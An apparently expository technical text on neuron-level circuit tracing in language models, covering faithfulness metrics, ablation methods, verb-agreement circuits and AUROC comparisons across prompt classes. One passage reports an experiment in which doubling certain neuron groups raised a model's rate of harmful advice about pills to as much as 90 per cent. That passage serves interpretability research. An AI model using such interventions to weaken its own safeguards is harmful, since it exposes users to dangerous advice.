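Neuron and edge scores are estimates from a linearised copy of the model. To check whether the highest-scoring neurons produce the behaviour, researchers ablate neurons in the original model and measure how the output changes. They can ablate everything outside the circuit to test whether the circuit is enough by itself, or ablate the circuit to test whether the rest of the model can produce the behaviour without it.

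### Faithfulness and completeness

Arora and colleagues express the results of these two tests as faithfulness and completeness. Let $m$ be the size of the behaviour, averaged over a set of test prompts. For verb agreement, $m$ is the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one. If $M$ is the full model, $\varnothing$ the model with every candidate neuron ablated, $C$ the model with only the circuit intact and $\bar{C}$ the model with only the circuit ablated, then

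$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Suppose the average difference is 4.0 in the full model, 0.4 with everything ablated, 3.4 with the circuit alone and 0.7 with the circuit removed. Then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{3.4 - 0.4}{4.0 - 0.4} = 0.83, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{0.7 - 0.4}{4.0 - 0.4} = 0.08.$$

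A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Subtracting $m(\varnothing)$ excludes the preference that would exist without any of the candidate neurons. If that preference were 3.0 instead of 0.4, the same circuit would have a faithfulness of 0.4.

Neither faithfulness nor completeness is enough by itself. Suppose a model has two separate routes to the right verb, each of which can produce the full preference, and the circuit contains only one. Its faithfulness is 1, but its completeness is also 1, because the other route still produces the preference when we ablate the circuit. Now suppose the model needs two groups of neurons together, and the circuit contains only one. Ablating the circuit removes the preference, so its completeness is 0, the best possible score. But its faithfulness is also 0, because the circuit can't produce the preference alone.

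Both measures use averages over prompts, which can hide failures. A circuit with a logit difference of 6.8 on half the prompts and zero on the other half also averages 3.4, so it has the same faithfulness, 0.83.

The result also depends on which units are candidates. When the candidates are MLP neurons, ablating everything means ablating all the MLP neurons but leaving the attention heads in place. A faithfulness near 1 then shows that the circuit's neurons are enough to reproduce the behaviour when every attention head is also in place.

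### How faithfulness can exceed 1

Some neurons oppose the behaviour, and ablating them makes it stronger. In the example above, suppose the supporting neurons add 4.6 to the baseline of 0.4 and the opposing neurons subtract 1.0, which gives the full model's 4.0. A circuit with only the supporting neurons has a difference of 5.0 and a faithfulness of 4.6/3.6, or 1.28.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, found five opposing neurons of this kind in Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. The model's average preference for the right verb was a log-probability difference of 3.48. Setting any one of these neurons to its average activation raised the preference by 2.7 to 7.0 per cent, and setting all five to their averages raised it by 24.7 per cent.

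A faithfulness of 1.28 is therefore no better than 0.72, since both are 0.28 away from the model's actual behaviour.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark has two ways of summarising faithfulness over circuits of different sizes. If $C_k$ is the circuit that contains a proportion $k$ of the model's units,

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 \text{faithfulness}(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - \text{faithfulness}(C_k)\big|\,dk.$$

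If faithfulness is 1.3 at half the circuit sizes and 0.7 at the other half, CPR is 1.0, the same as for a method that is perfect at every size, but CMD is 0.3 instead of 0, so it detects the errors. CMD is the better measure for explaining what the model does, whereas CPR rewards finding components that push the behaviour as far as possible.

### Mean, zero and counterfactual ablation

The result also depends on the value that replaces an ablated activation. Besides zero and the dataset mean, researchers can use the activation from a contrasting prompt, which is called counterfactual ablation. One of the neurons that Yao and colleagues studied, neuron 3,793 in layer 5 of Pythia-1B, has an average activation of 3.31 on plural nouns and −0.10 on singular ones. For a typical prompt of each kind, the three methods give:

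| Subject | Actual activation | Zero | Mean | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | 3.31 | 0 | 1.60 | −0.10 |
| Singular | −0.10 | 0 | 1.60 | 3.31 |

Zero ablation hardly changes this neuron's activation on singular subjects, so a test that used it would suggest that the neuron matters only for plurals. Mean ablation shifts the activation by about 1.7 for both singular and plural subjects and removes the information about grammatical number, but the neuron may seldom take the mean value, 1.60, on real nouns. Counterfactual ablation uses a realistic value that passes the wrong grammatical number to later layers. This makes the test harder, because the circuit has to produce the behaviour despite misleading signals as well as missing ones.

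Mean ablation also preserves what the prompts in the dataset have in common, so the circuit needs to include only what distinguishes one prompt from another. Under zero ablation, the circuit would also have to include neurons that prepare the model to produce a verb at all.

Scores from different kinds of ablation aren't directly comparable, because the baseline $m(\varnothing)$ changes too. With a balanced set of singular and plural prompts, mean-ablating everything should leave a preference near zero. If counterfactually ablating everything reverses the model's answer, the baseline is −4.0. A circuit with a difference of 3.4 then has a faithfulness of 7.4/8.0, or 0.93, compared with 0.83 in the original example.

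Arora and colleagues describe their agreement tests as using mean ablation, with zero ablation as an additional check, but they write in an appendix that those tests used counterfactual ablation. This makes it unclear how hard the main test was.

### The verb-agreement benchmark

The agreement tests use four types of sentence from a benchmark by Marks and colleagues. Each example is a pair of unfinished sentences that require different forms of the same verb:

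| Sentence type | Prompt | Contrasting prompt | Right verb for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject only | The parents | The parent | are / is |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | The athlete that the manager | like / likes |
| After a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | The athletes that the managers like | does / do |
| After a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | The secretary near the cars | have / has |

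In the last two types, the model has to ignore a noun that is closer to the verb than the subject is. For example, after "The athlete that the managers like", the correct verb is singular even though the nearer noun, "managers", is plural.

For each sentence type, Arora and colleagues used the 300 training pairs to choose the $k$ highest-scoring units, then measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 held-out pairs. For each $k$, they averaged the results over the four types. Each circuit therefore describes a whole sentence type, unlike the Dallas circuit, which describes a single prompt.

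The experiment compared seven kinds of unit in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, before chat tuning. Four were the model's own coordinates in the MLP activations, MLP outputs, attention outputs and residual stream. The other three were SAE features for the MLP outputs, attention outputs and residual stream. The SAEs came from Llama Scope, a public collection trained on this model, and had eight features for every coordinate they reconstructed. An SAE's reconstruction error could also enter the circuit if its score was high enough. Counting this error as one node favours the SAEs in a comparison of circuit sizes, because the error is a whole vector rather than a single number.

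With integrated gradients, using MLP activations instead of MLP outputs made circuits a hundred times smaller. This removed much of the gap between neurons and SAE features, but the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger. With RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons reached near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. A prompt such as "The secretaries near the cars", which is six tokens including the start-of-text marker, has about 2.75 million candidates, so the circuit contains roughly one in 14,000 of them.

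RelP improved faithfulness for the MLP outputs and the residual stream, but only slightly for SAEs trained on MLP outputs and not at all for SAEs trained on the residual stream. The gap closed partly because the better attribution method helped neurons more than it helped SAE features. Arora and colleagues don't explain this difference. They present the results mainly as curves, with few exact numbers, so we can't say precisely how close the two kinds of circuit are.

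In the unpaired tests, MLP activations again gave the smallest circuits, and RelP did better than integrated gradients under both mean and zero ablation. The small circuits are therefore less likely to depend on subtracting a contrasting prompt or on replacing activations with their averages.

Arora and colleagues repeated the paired tests on Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. In the smaller model, MLP activations again gave circuits about 100 times smaller than MLP outputs did, so their advantage isn't specific to Llama. In both models, MLP activations were competitive with SAE features, though not clearly equal to them. For the 2-billion-parameter model, they tried SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features, and circuit size differed little between the two.

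### A benchmark of attention heads and whole MLP blocks

On average, RelP only matched attribution patching on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which scores attention heads and whole MLP blocks instead of single neurons. The results for each task are CMD values under counterfactual ablation, so lower is better. EAP is attribution patching applied to edges, and EAP-IG-inputs is IG-inputs applied to edges.

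| Task | RelP | EAP | EAP-IG-inputs | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name in a sentence | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Arithmetic | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| School science questions, easy | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.74 |
| School science questions, hard | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| Average | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.74 |

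RelP wins outright only on the hard science questions. The printed task scores average 0.084 for RelP and 0.080 for EAP, but they are too heavily rounded for that difference to be meaningful. Arora and colleagues also reported the best of several RelP variants, which gives RelP a slight advantage. The agreement tests, which used single neurons as the units, are much better evidence for using RelP in neuron tracing.

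### Learned masks

Gradient methods score each neuron with the rest of the model intact, but the faithfulness test removes almost all the other neurons. A neuron's usefulness in the intact model may not match its usefulness in a small circuit. Researchers can instead train a mask, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that specifies how much of each unit to keep, so that the remaining units preserve the behaviour.

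Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, trained one ranking for all circuit sizes. (Aryaman Arora is the first author of this paper and of the paper on neuron circuits.) Every unit starts with a score of zero, and each training step works as follows:

1. Choose a budget $k$ at random, which is the number of units to keep.
2. Add the same constant $c$ to every score, and choose $c$ so that the mask values $\sigma(s_i + c)$ add up to $k$.
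3. Run the model on a prompt. Replace each unit's activation with a mixture of its computed value and its value on a contrasting prompt, in proportions set by the mask.
4. Measure how strongly the model still prefers the original answer, and use the gradient to adjust the scores.

For example, with a budget of 1, three units with scores of 2, 0 and −2 get mask values of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. With a budget of 2, they get about 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every value increases with the budget and the units stay in the same order, so the smaller circuits are nested inside the larger ones like Russian dolls, which explains the name.

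On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark's official test, the method averaged 5.6 across models and tasks on CPR, the main measure, compared with 1.95 for the next entry. A circuit that was exactly faithful at every size would score about 1, so a score of 5.6 means that the selected components exaggerate the model's preference several times over. The training encourages this because its objective is to make the logit difference as large as possible. The method is good at finding components that support an answer, but this score isn't evidence that its circuits resemble the full model.

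Arora, Acharya and colleagues point out this flaw in CPR and another. CPR gives equal weight to equal ranges of circuit size, so half the score comes from circuits with more than half of the model's units. The smallest circuit it includes has 0.1 per cent of the units. For single neurons on a six-token prompt, that is about 2,750 neurons, so CPR does not measure circuits of 200 neurons.

They therefore introduced another measure, compactness, which uses the share of prompts on which the circuit prefers the right answer by any margin, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. Exaggerating the preference doesn't raise this score, but a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. The logarithmic scale gives small circuits more weight.

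They then applied the method to individual MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, on tasks that included the four agreement types. The learned masks had the highest CPR for every kind of unit they tried. On compactness, the masks beat integrated gradients for some units and came close behind for others. They also won on compactness when small budgets were drawn more often during training. Integrated gradients was therefore nearly as good as a trained mask at finding small circuits that choose the right answer. The masks needed 5,000 training steps on these tasks, whereas RelP needs one backward pass per prompt.

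They didn't test RelP, so we don't know whether learned masks produce better neuron circuits than RelP does. They tested AttnLRP, a related method that also modifies the gradients, and its rankings of whole attention heads and MLP blocks were similar to those from the learned masks. The rankings from the weaker gradient methods differed from the masks' rankings for MLP blocks but not for attention heads, which suggests that the choice of attribution method matters most for MLPs.

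A mask trained by ablation may also explain the model's normal behaviour poorly, because training can find any set of units that gives the right answer once the rest are disrupted, including units that usually contribute little. RelP's scores come from an ordinary run of the model, so a later ablation test is a more independent check on them.

### An agreement circuit of 18 neurons

Yao and colleagues used RelP to find a much smaller agreement circuit in Pythia-1B. They found the circuit with 400 pairs of prompts like "The key to the cabinet" and tested it on 192 pairs. They began with 21 neurons, most with high RelP scores and a few picked by hand using another method, and then removed the three that mattered least. The final circuit has 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons are at the subject, and the head carries information from there to the end of the prompt, where the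 other eight influence the choice of verb.

They measured necessity and sufficiency. Let $G$ be the preference for the right verb, $G_{\text{avg}}$ the preference after mean ablation of the circuit, $G_{\text{swap}}$ the preference after giving the circuit its activations from the contrasting prompt, and $G_{\text{opp}}$ the preference for the same verb on that contrasting prompt. Then

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G - G_{\text{avg}}}{G} = \frac{3.48 - 0.76}{3.48} = 0.78,$$

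$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{G - G_{\text{swap}}}{G - G_{\text{opp}}} = \frac{3.48 + 2.29}{3.48 + 3.48} = 0.83.$$

Necessity is roughly one minus completeness. Sufficiency is easier to achieve than faithfulness, because the rest of the model stays intact and can contribute to changing the verb. If all the information about grammatical number passed through one attention head, swapping that head's activations would reverse the answer, even though the model also needs many neurons before and after it.

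The attention head accounts for much of the result. By itself it has a necessity of 67 per cent and a sufficiency of 68 per cent, and adding the 18 neurons raises these by 11 and 15 percentage points. These figures don't separate the neurons' importance from the head's, because the neurons at the subject act largely through the head. But they show that the 18 neurons without any attention heads wouldn't adequately describe the circuit.

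In a test closer to faithfulness, Yao and colleagues took all the MLP neurons outside the circuit, in the layers and positions they were studying, and replaced their activations with activations from random prompts. When the subject of the random prompt had the opposite grammatical number, the preference was 3.54, almost the same as the original 3.48, so the replaced neurons carried little of the information about number. The test didn't cover the first MLP block or the neurons at the preposition. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the neurons at the preposition also carry some of the signal, and they don't claim that the circuit is complete.

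They also checked how far the choice of neurons depends on the scoring method:

| Rankings compared | Shared among the top 50 | Shared among the top 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| RelP and integrated gradients | 44 | Not reported |
| RelP with a zero baseline and with a contrasting prompt | 50 | 944 |
| RelP through attention and the residual stream only, and RelP through later MLP blocks as well | 42 | 356 |

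All 18 neurons in the final circuit were among the top 35 for both RelP and integrated gradients, so the most important neurons don't depend much on the method. Longer lists are less stable, and the two versions of RelP in the last row share only about a third of their top 1,024 neurons. Yet both sets, combined with the relevant attention heads, had a necessity and sufficiency of about 95 per cent or more. Different large circuits can therefore pass the same tests, so we shouldn't conclude much from the presence of any one low-ranked neuron.

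The circuit's size also depends on how long the model has trained. Yao and colleagues counted how many neurons at the subject were needed for a necessity and sufficiency of at least 50 per cent. In Pythia-1B, the number fell from 555 after 2,000 training steps to 31 at the end of training (143,000 steps), while accuracy fell from 99.0 to 94.8 per cent. The model could already choose the right verb when its circuit was spread over hundreds of neurons, so good performance doesn't guarantee a sparse circuit.

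They found a similar decline in most of ten smaller Pythia models trained from different random starting points. In one of the ten, the training loss rose suddenly, but the model remained good at agreement. It needed 12 neurons at the last measurement before the rise. By the end of training it needed 30, and none of the 12 was among them. So even within one training run, a model can keep a behaviour while replacing the neurons that produce it.

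### From template sentences to ordinary text

Agreement templates are useful for testing because researchers know the right answer and can change one word at a time. The subject also appears at the same token position in every prompt of a given type, so researchers can average a neuron's scores and activations at each position. The 40 held-out pairs follow the same template as the training pairs. Good results on them show that the circuit works beyond the training examples, but don't show whether it works in other kinds of sentence.

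Yao and colleagues tested this directly by applying their circuit, which they had found with prepositional phrases, to other sentences:

| Sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "The guard near the doctors" | 78% | 83% |
| "The guard that liked the doctor" | 86% | 89% |
| "The guard that the doctor liked" | 76% | 80% |
| "The guard" | 67% | 78% |
| Sentences from Wikipedia articles | 73% | 82% |

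The circuit also worked with new subjects (82 per cent sufficiency) and with 36 new verbs (85 per cent). Adding an opening phrase such as "At the office" or lengthening the phrase before the verb made little difference. These results are good evidence that the circuit handles number agreement in general, not just for one set of words.

The circuit failed when Yao and colleagues added an adverb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". Sufficiency fell to 42 per cent, and after the swap the model still gave the original verb a slightly higher probability. Yao and colleagues suggest that the neurons at the end of the prompt may work only when the verb comes directly after a noun phrase. The neurons at the subject might still contribute, while different neurons determine the verb after an adverb. Nothing in the original tests would have predicted that adding one common word would make the circuit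 fail.

The 80 Wikipedia sentences are closer to ordinary text, but they are also a narrow selection. Each begins with "The" followed directly by the subject, as in "The origins of Imagism are" and "The budget of the film is", so the subject is in the same place as in the templates. Yao and colleagues changed past-tense verbs to the present and wrote the contrasting versions by hand. The test shows that the circuit works on natural vocabulary and longer phrases, but it doesn't cover questions, pronouns or subjects in the middle of a paragraph.

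The templates also simplify the prediction, because the test measures only the choice between two forms of a verb. In ordinary text, the model also has to predict that a verb comes next and which verb it is. Mean ablation over sentences of one type preserves much of the information needed for this. The 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B are therefore enough to choose between "has" and "have" after a phrase like "The secretaries near the cars", but probably not enough to predict "have" from the whole vocabulary.

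The same problem would arise in testing the Dallas circuit. Arora and colleagues report steering experiments for it, but no faithfulness or completeness scores. We could keep its 257 neurons, set the others to their averages over the 50 questions about state capitals, and see whether the model still answers "Austin". But all 50 questions ask for a capital, so the averages would preserve much of the activity that leads the model to name one. If the model still answered "Austin", that would show that the 257 neurons identify the right state and city. To test whether they also make the model name a capital, we would have to average over a wider range of questions.

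## Circuit records and how they are combined across a dataset

Tracing a prompt produces a circuit record, which stores the neurons that survived pruning, their scores and the edges between them. One record can help explain one answer, but to find out which neurons matter for Arabic prompts, or for every question about a capital, researchers have to combine records from many prompts. The main difficulty is that a neuron that scores below the pruning threshold on a prompt has no entry in that prompt's record, so its score is unknown.

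### What a record contains

According to Transluce's documentation, a saved file holds the neurons' attributions, their activation maps and the edge weights. The documentation doesn't list the individual fields, so those below come from the definitions in the two papers by Arora and colleagues. The example is neuron L23/N8079−, which helps the model name a capital in the Dallas circuit. Its token position and all the quantities are invented.

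| Field | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The Dallas question, with the reply started as "Answer:" | The text that the model received |
| Target tokens | Austin, Texas, The, Oklahoma, Dallas | The five tokens whose logits add up to the target, here 90 |
| Layer | 23 | The 24th of 32 layers, because counting starts at zero |
| Neuron number | 8,079 | One of the 14,336 neurons in that layer |
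| Token position | The colon after "Answer" | Where the neuron had this activation |
| Activation | −3.0 | The neuron's value at that position |
| Sign | − | The sign of the activation |
| Score | 2.7 | The activation times a gradient of −0.9 |
| Share of target | 3.0% | 2.7 divided by 90 |
| Incoming edge | From L21/N3093+, flow 0.4 | The part of the earlier neuron's effect that passes through this one |
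| Outgoing edge | To the "Austin" logit, 1.9 | The part of the score that goes directly to this logit |

Each circuit record needs a separate field for the target tokens because the settings don't make fully clear which tokens were traced. In Transluce's code, a dataset file gives each prompt a label such as "Austin", and a comment describes the labels as the tokens to trace. But another setting gives the number of top logits to trace. A neuron's score can differ greatly depending on whether the label or the top logits are traced.

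The minus in the label L23/N8079− means that the neuron's activation is negative. It doesn't mean that the neuron opposes the answer, because the label leaves out the sign of the score, along with the token position. Arora and colleagues list two neurons with negative activations and opposite effects on Arabic prompts. L31/N4787− has an average share of 9.42 per cent, and L31/N747− has an average share of −2.44 per cent.

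### Comparing classes of prompts

For the antonym task, Arora and colleagues wrote 54 prompts such as "What is the opposite of big?", using six words in each of nine languages. They then compared classes of prompts, for example Arabic prompts with all the others. The comparison works as follows:

1. Trace each prompt separately and prune its neurons.
2. Add up each neuron's scores over the token positions, so that it has one score per prompt. Treat positive and negative activations as two separate entries, such as L31/N9428+ and L31/N9428−.
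3. Average each entry's share of the target over the prompts in the class, and again over the prompts outside it.
4. Compute the AUROC, which measures how well the scores separate the two groups.

If $D^+$ is the set of prompts in the class and $D^-$ is the set of all the others, the AUROC of neuron $v$ is

$$\mathrm{AUROC}(v) = P\big[\mathrm{Attr}_v(x^+) > \mathrm{Attr}_v(x^-)\big],$$

where $x^+$ and $x^-$ are random prompts from the two sets and $\mathrm{Attr}_v$ is the neuron's score. A value of 1 means that every prompt in the class has a higher score than every prompt outside it. A value of 0 means the reverse, so the neuron separates the classes just as well.

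Researchers can label the same 54 records by language, word or pair of opposites to answer different questions, without running new traces. Each language has 6 prompts, each word has 9, and each of the three pairs (size, speed and temperature) has 18.

Arora and colleagues describe the sum over tokens when they plot scores for addition problems. Their tables have no token positions, so they presumably used the same sum there. Some such step is necessary because a prompt in Hindi and its English translation don't have matching token positions. The sum is valid because all the scores belong to one layer and therefore don't overlap. But it doesn't show where the neuron acts, and scores of opposite sign at two positions would cancel.

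AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the averages are needed to show the size of the difference. L31/N4787− separates Arabic from the other languages perfectly and contributes almost only on Arabic prompts, with an average share of 9.42 per cent on those prompts and 0.01 per cent on the rest. L19/N464− also separates English perfectly, but it contributes in every language, with an average share of 1.25 per cent on English prompts and 0.88 per cent on the rest.

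An entry can have a high AUROC even if it is absent from the class. When Arora and colleagues looked for neurons that distinguish sums ending in 5, L31/N9428− had an AUROC of 0.939. Its average share was 0.00 per cent for those sums and −0.61 per cent for the rest, so it separates the classes by lowering the target on other sums. The positive entry for the same neuron, L31/N9428+, averaged 0.50 per cent for sums ending in 5 and 0.04 per cent for the rest. Both entries are needed to see that the neuron tends to raise the target on sums ending in 5 and lower it on others.

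The cut-offs for selecting neurons vary by task. In the addition tables, Arora and colleagues listed neurons with an AUROC of at least 0.8 or at most 0.2. For their overview of the antonym task, they used 0.9 and 0.1. For the gender task, they used 0.8 and 0.2 but also required an average share above 2.5 per cent within the class, which removes neurons that separate the classes reliably but contribute little.

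### Averaging before selecting

In the verb-agreement tests, Arora and colleagues combined prompts in the opposite order. They averaged the scores first and then selected one circuit for each sentence type. The two orders can select very different neurons. Four invented neurons on 50 questions about capitals show why, assuming that the threshold of 0.5 per cent applies to absolute values:

| Share of target on the 50 prompts | Records that include the neuron | Average share |
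|---|---|---|
| 3% on every prompt | 50 | 3% |
| 0.3% on every prompt | 0 | 0.3% |
| 6% on one prompt, 0% on the others | 1 | 0.12% |
| 2% on half the prompts, −2% on the other half | 50 | 0% |

Averaging first favours neurons that do the same thing on every prompt, even if their effect is weak. It would find a neuron that helps name any capital, but would dilute the effect of one that matters only for Texas. Tracing each prompt separately would reveal the Texas neuron on the Dallas question, but would miss a neuron that contributes a steady 0.3 per cent across prompts.

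A neuron like the one in the last row could easily occur in verb agreement. For example, a neuron that always favours plural verbs supports the right answer when the subject is plural and opposes it when the subject is singular. With a zero baseline, its scores could cancel in the average. A class comparison would detect it, because its scores differ in sign between singular and plural subjects.

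Researchers use a pooled circuit to identify a fixed set of neurons that is enough for a task, and they can check that set with a faithfulness test. Yao and colleagues also chose their agreement neurons from averaged scores. Separate records show which neurons matter on each prompt and how that changes with the language, the word or the answer. A list of neurons with high AUROCs isn't a circuit in the same sense, because the neurons may never have appeared together in one record and nobody has tested whether they are enough to produce an answer.

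Separate traces also work on prompts whose token positions don't match, but the best time Transluce reports is about 10 seconds per prompt for Llama 3.1 8B on one H100. At that rate, the 54 antonym prompts would take 9 minutes, and the 10,000 addition problems that Arora and colleagues used would take about 28 hours.

### What happens to pruned scores

To compare classes, researchers need a value for every prompt, including those where a neuron falls below the threshold. Suppose a neuron has shares of 2.4 and 2.1 per cent on two of the three prompts in a class and falls below the threshold on the third. On three prompts outside the class, it has a share of 0.6 per cent on one and falls below the threshold on the other two.

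If we set the missing values to zero, the prompts in the class have shares of 2.4, 2.1 and 0, and the others have 0, 0 and 0.6. Pairing each prompt in the class with each one outside it gives nine pairs. The shares of 2.4 and 2.1 are higher in all six of their pairs, while the class's 0 is tied in two pairs and lower in one. Counting each tie as half gives 7 out of 9, or an AUROC of 0.78.

Now suppose the missing shares were really 0.4 per cent in the class and 0.1 per cent on each of the two prompts outside it. The 0.4 beats both 0.1s and loses only to the 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Leaving out the missing values instead would give a third answer:

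| Treatment of pruned scores | Average in the class | Average outside it | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 1.50% | 0.20% | 0.78 |
| Left out | 2.25% | 0.60% | 1.00 |
| Actual values | 1.63% | 0.27% | 0.89 |

Setting scores to zero can also make a neuron look more specific than it is. If its actual shares are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 per cent on three prompts in the class and 0.4 per cent on each of three prompts outside it, the averages are nearly equal, at 0.43 and 0.40 per cent, and the AUROC is 0.67. After pruning at 0.5 per cent and filling with zeros, the averages become 0.40 and 0.00 per cent and the AUROC rises to 0.83. A neuron with an average of 0.00 per cent outside a class may therefore still contribute there.

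Arora and colleagues don't say how they treated pruned scores in their tables, but the numbers suggest that they used zeros. If a neuron appears with a positive score in $j$ of the $n$ prompts in a class and in no others, zero-filling gives

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{j}{n} + \frac{1}{2}\Big(1 - \frac{j}{n}\Big) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{j}{2n}.$$

With negative scores the result is $\frac{1}{2} - \frac{j}{2n}$. Only a few values are possible, and they recur throughout the antonym tables:

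| Prompts where the neuron appears | AUROC, positive scores | Example | AUROC, negative scores | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 6 | 0.917 | L31/N3923+ for Arabic | 0.083 | L31/N10131+ for Russian |
| 8 of 9 | 0.944 | L14/N9193+ for "slow" | 0.056 | L26/N10210+ for "hot" |
| 7 of 9 | 0.889 | L22/N9062+ for "big" | 0.111 | L23/N9337− for "big" |

All six examples have an average of 0.00 per cent outside the class. Unpruned scores would almost never tie, so they wouldn't produce these fractions so regularly. The values also show that ties count as half a win, although the printed definition uses a strict inequality. Under that definition, a neuron that appears in five of six prompts and nowhere else would have an AUROC of 0.833.

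The averages support the same inference. L25/N7423+ has an average share of 10.55 per cent on the 9 prompts about "slow" and 0.05 per cent on the other 45. If those averages cover every prompt, its shares add up to 97.2. Its average is 5.40 per cent on the 18 prompts about speed ("fast" and "slow") and 0.00 per cent on the rest, and 97.2 divided by 18 is exactly 5.40. But its AUROC for speed, 0.889, implies that it appears in only 14 of those 18 prompts. If the averages covered only prompts where the neuron appears, its average for speed would be about 6.8 per cent.

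Some zeros probably occur instead because positive and negative activations have separate entries. L31/N9428−, for example, has no entry on a prompt where the neuron's activation is positive, however large its score. A few averages also seem too low for the threshold. L26/N10433− has an AUROC of 0.833 for "hot", which is consistent with an entry on six of the nine prompts. Its average share is 0.25 per cent, or about 0.38 per cent across those six, which is below the 0.5 per cent a neuron should need to be kept. Scores of opposite sign at different token positions could explain this, or the tables may use a slightly different total.

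In the ADAG paper, Arora and colleagues instead treat a pruned neuron as unobserved. They measure the similarity of two neurons by averaging only over the prompts where both survived pruning. This avoids treating a missing score as evidence of a difference, but the average may include very few prompts. If two neurons appear together in only one of 50 prompts and have a similarity of 0.9 there, their overall similarity is 0.9. Counting the other 49 prompts as zeros would reduce it to 0.018.

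Researchers can avoid this problem because RelP computes every neuron's score before the threshold removes any. They could store each neuron's total for each prompt and apply the threshold only to the graph. At two bytes per number, the totals for all 458,752 neurons would take less than a megabyte per prompt, or about 9 gigabytes for the 10,000 addition problems. Alternatively, they could trace the circuits as usual, list every neuron that passed the threshold on at least one prompt, and run one more backward pass per prompt to collect the missing scores.

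Edges are harder to recover. A record can include an edge only if both its neurons survived, so if two neurons each survive on 70 per cent of prompts, independently of each other, the edge between them can appear on at most 49 per cent. Filling in the missing edges would require new edge calculations, because the stored scores are not enough.

### From a high AUROC to a role

A perfect AUROC is unlikely to arise by chance, even in a dataset of only 54 prompts. There are 25,827,165 ways to choose 6 prompts from 54, so if a neuron's scores were randomly ordered, the six Arabic prompts would have the six highest scores about once in 26 million times.

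About one random ordering in 4,100 would pass the looser cut-off of 0.9. Because there are nine languages and low values count as well as high ones, about four neurons in a thousand would pass by chance. Fifty-four circuits the size of the Dallas one would contain at most about 13,900 different neurons, so we might expect about 60 false positives. Arora and colleagues found hundreds of language neurons, so chance might explain some of the weaker ones but not the overall result.

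A more serious problem is that the prompts in a class usually share more than the labelled property. All the Arabic prompts have Arabic script, Arabic grammar and presumably an Arabic answer, and a neuron that responds to any of these could have an AUROC of 1. For example, L0/N2765− separates English prompts perfectly, with averages of 2.59 and 0.07 per cent, and its automatic description refers to tokens that correspond to "Answer". The researchers don't say whether they translated the opening "Answer:" for the other languages. If they did, this neuron may only detect one English word.

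The word labels have a clearer confound, because every question about "big" has "small" as its answer. A neuron can separate these prompts by responding to the word in the question or by helping to produce the answer. The descriptions suggest that the tables contain both kinds. For "hot", L16/N1694+ has an AUROC of 1.000 and a description about the word "hot". For "big", L27/N3345− also has an AUROC of 1.000, but its description is about phrases for small or medium things. For "cold", L26/N5654+ has an AUROC of 0.988 and a description about high temperatures. Calling the last two "big" and "cold" neurons would confuse the word in the question with the answer. Adding questions that ask for a synonym of "big" would help distinguish the two kinds, because the word in the question would stay the same while the answer changed.

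Differences in the target can also make a neuron's share differ between classes when its score does not. A score of 2.7 is 3.0 per cent of a target of 90 but 2.7 per cent of a target of 100. If the top five logits always had a higher sum on Arabic prompts, a neuron with the same score everywhere would have a lower share on every Arabic prompt and an AUROC of 0. The formula uses scores but the tables report shares, so it isn't clear whether this affects the published AUROCs. It could contribute to the very low values for always-active neurons in the gender task.

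Researchers can test a proposed role by intervening on the neurons. Yao and colleagues describe RelP as a "hypothesis generator" and confirm its candidates by ablation. The ADAG paper includes an experiment that shows why this matters. It began with a prompt that sometimes leads Llama 3.1 8B to give harmful advice about pills, and with about 150 variants whose success rates earlier researchers had measured. Arora and colleagues correlated these rates with the scores of groups of neurons. They then set each group's activations to zero, or doubled them, on the original prompt:

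| Group | Correlation with harmful advice | Harmful replies at zero | Harmful replies when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| C9 | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| C16 | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| C8 | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| C1 | +0.24 | 56% | 38% |

Without intervention, 28 per cent of replies were harmful. A negative correlation suggests that a group prevents harmful advice, so removing the group should produce more harmful replies. Removing C3 did so. C9 had a positive correlation, and removing it reduced harmful replies, as expected. These were the two strongest correlations. The three weaker ones, for C16, C8 and C1, didn't predict the direction of the effect. For example, the correlations suggested that C16 and C8 were protective, but removing either group eliminated harmful replies.

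Arora and colleagues think C16 is involved in following instructions in general. If so, C16 may be necessary for giving any advice, good or bad, and its negative correlation may come from another difference between the prompts.

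## Grouping and describing neurons automatically

A researcher who spent five minutes on each of the 257 neurons in the Dallas circuit would need about 21 hours to explain one answer. Researchers therefore sort neurons with similar roles into groups, often called supernodes. Arora and colleagues first did this by hand for the Dallas circuit, with groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". In April 2026 they released ADAG, which automates this for a whole dataset. It measures each neuron's role on each prompt, groups neurons with similar roles, and uses language models to describe the groups and score the descriptions.

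### Attribution profiles

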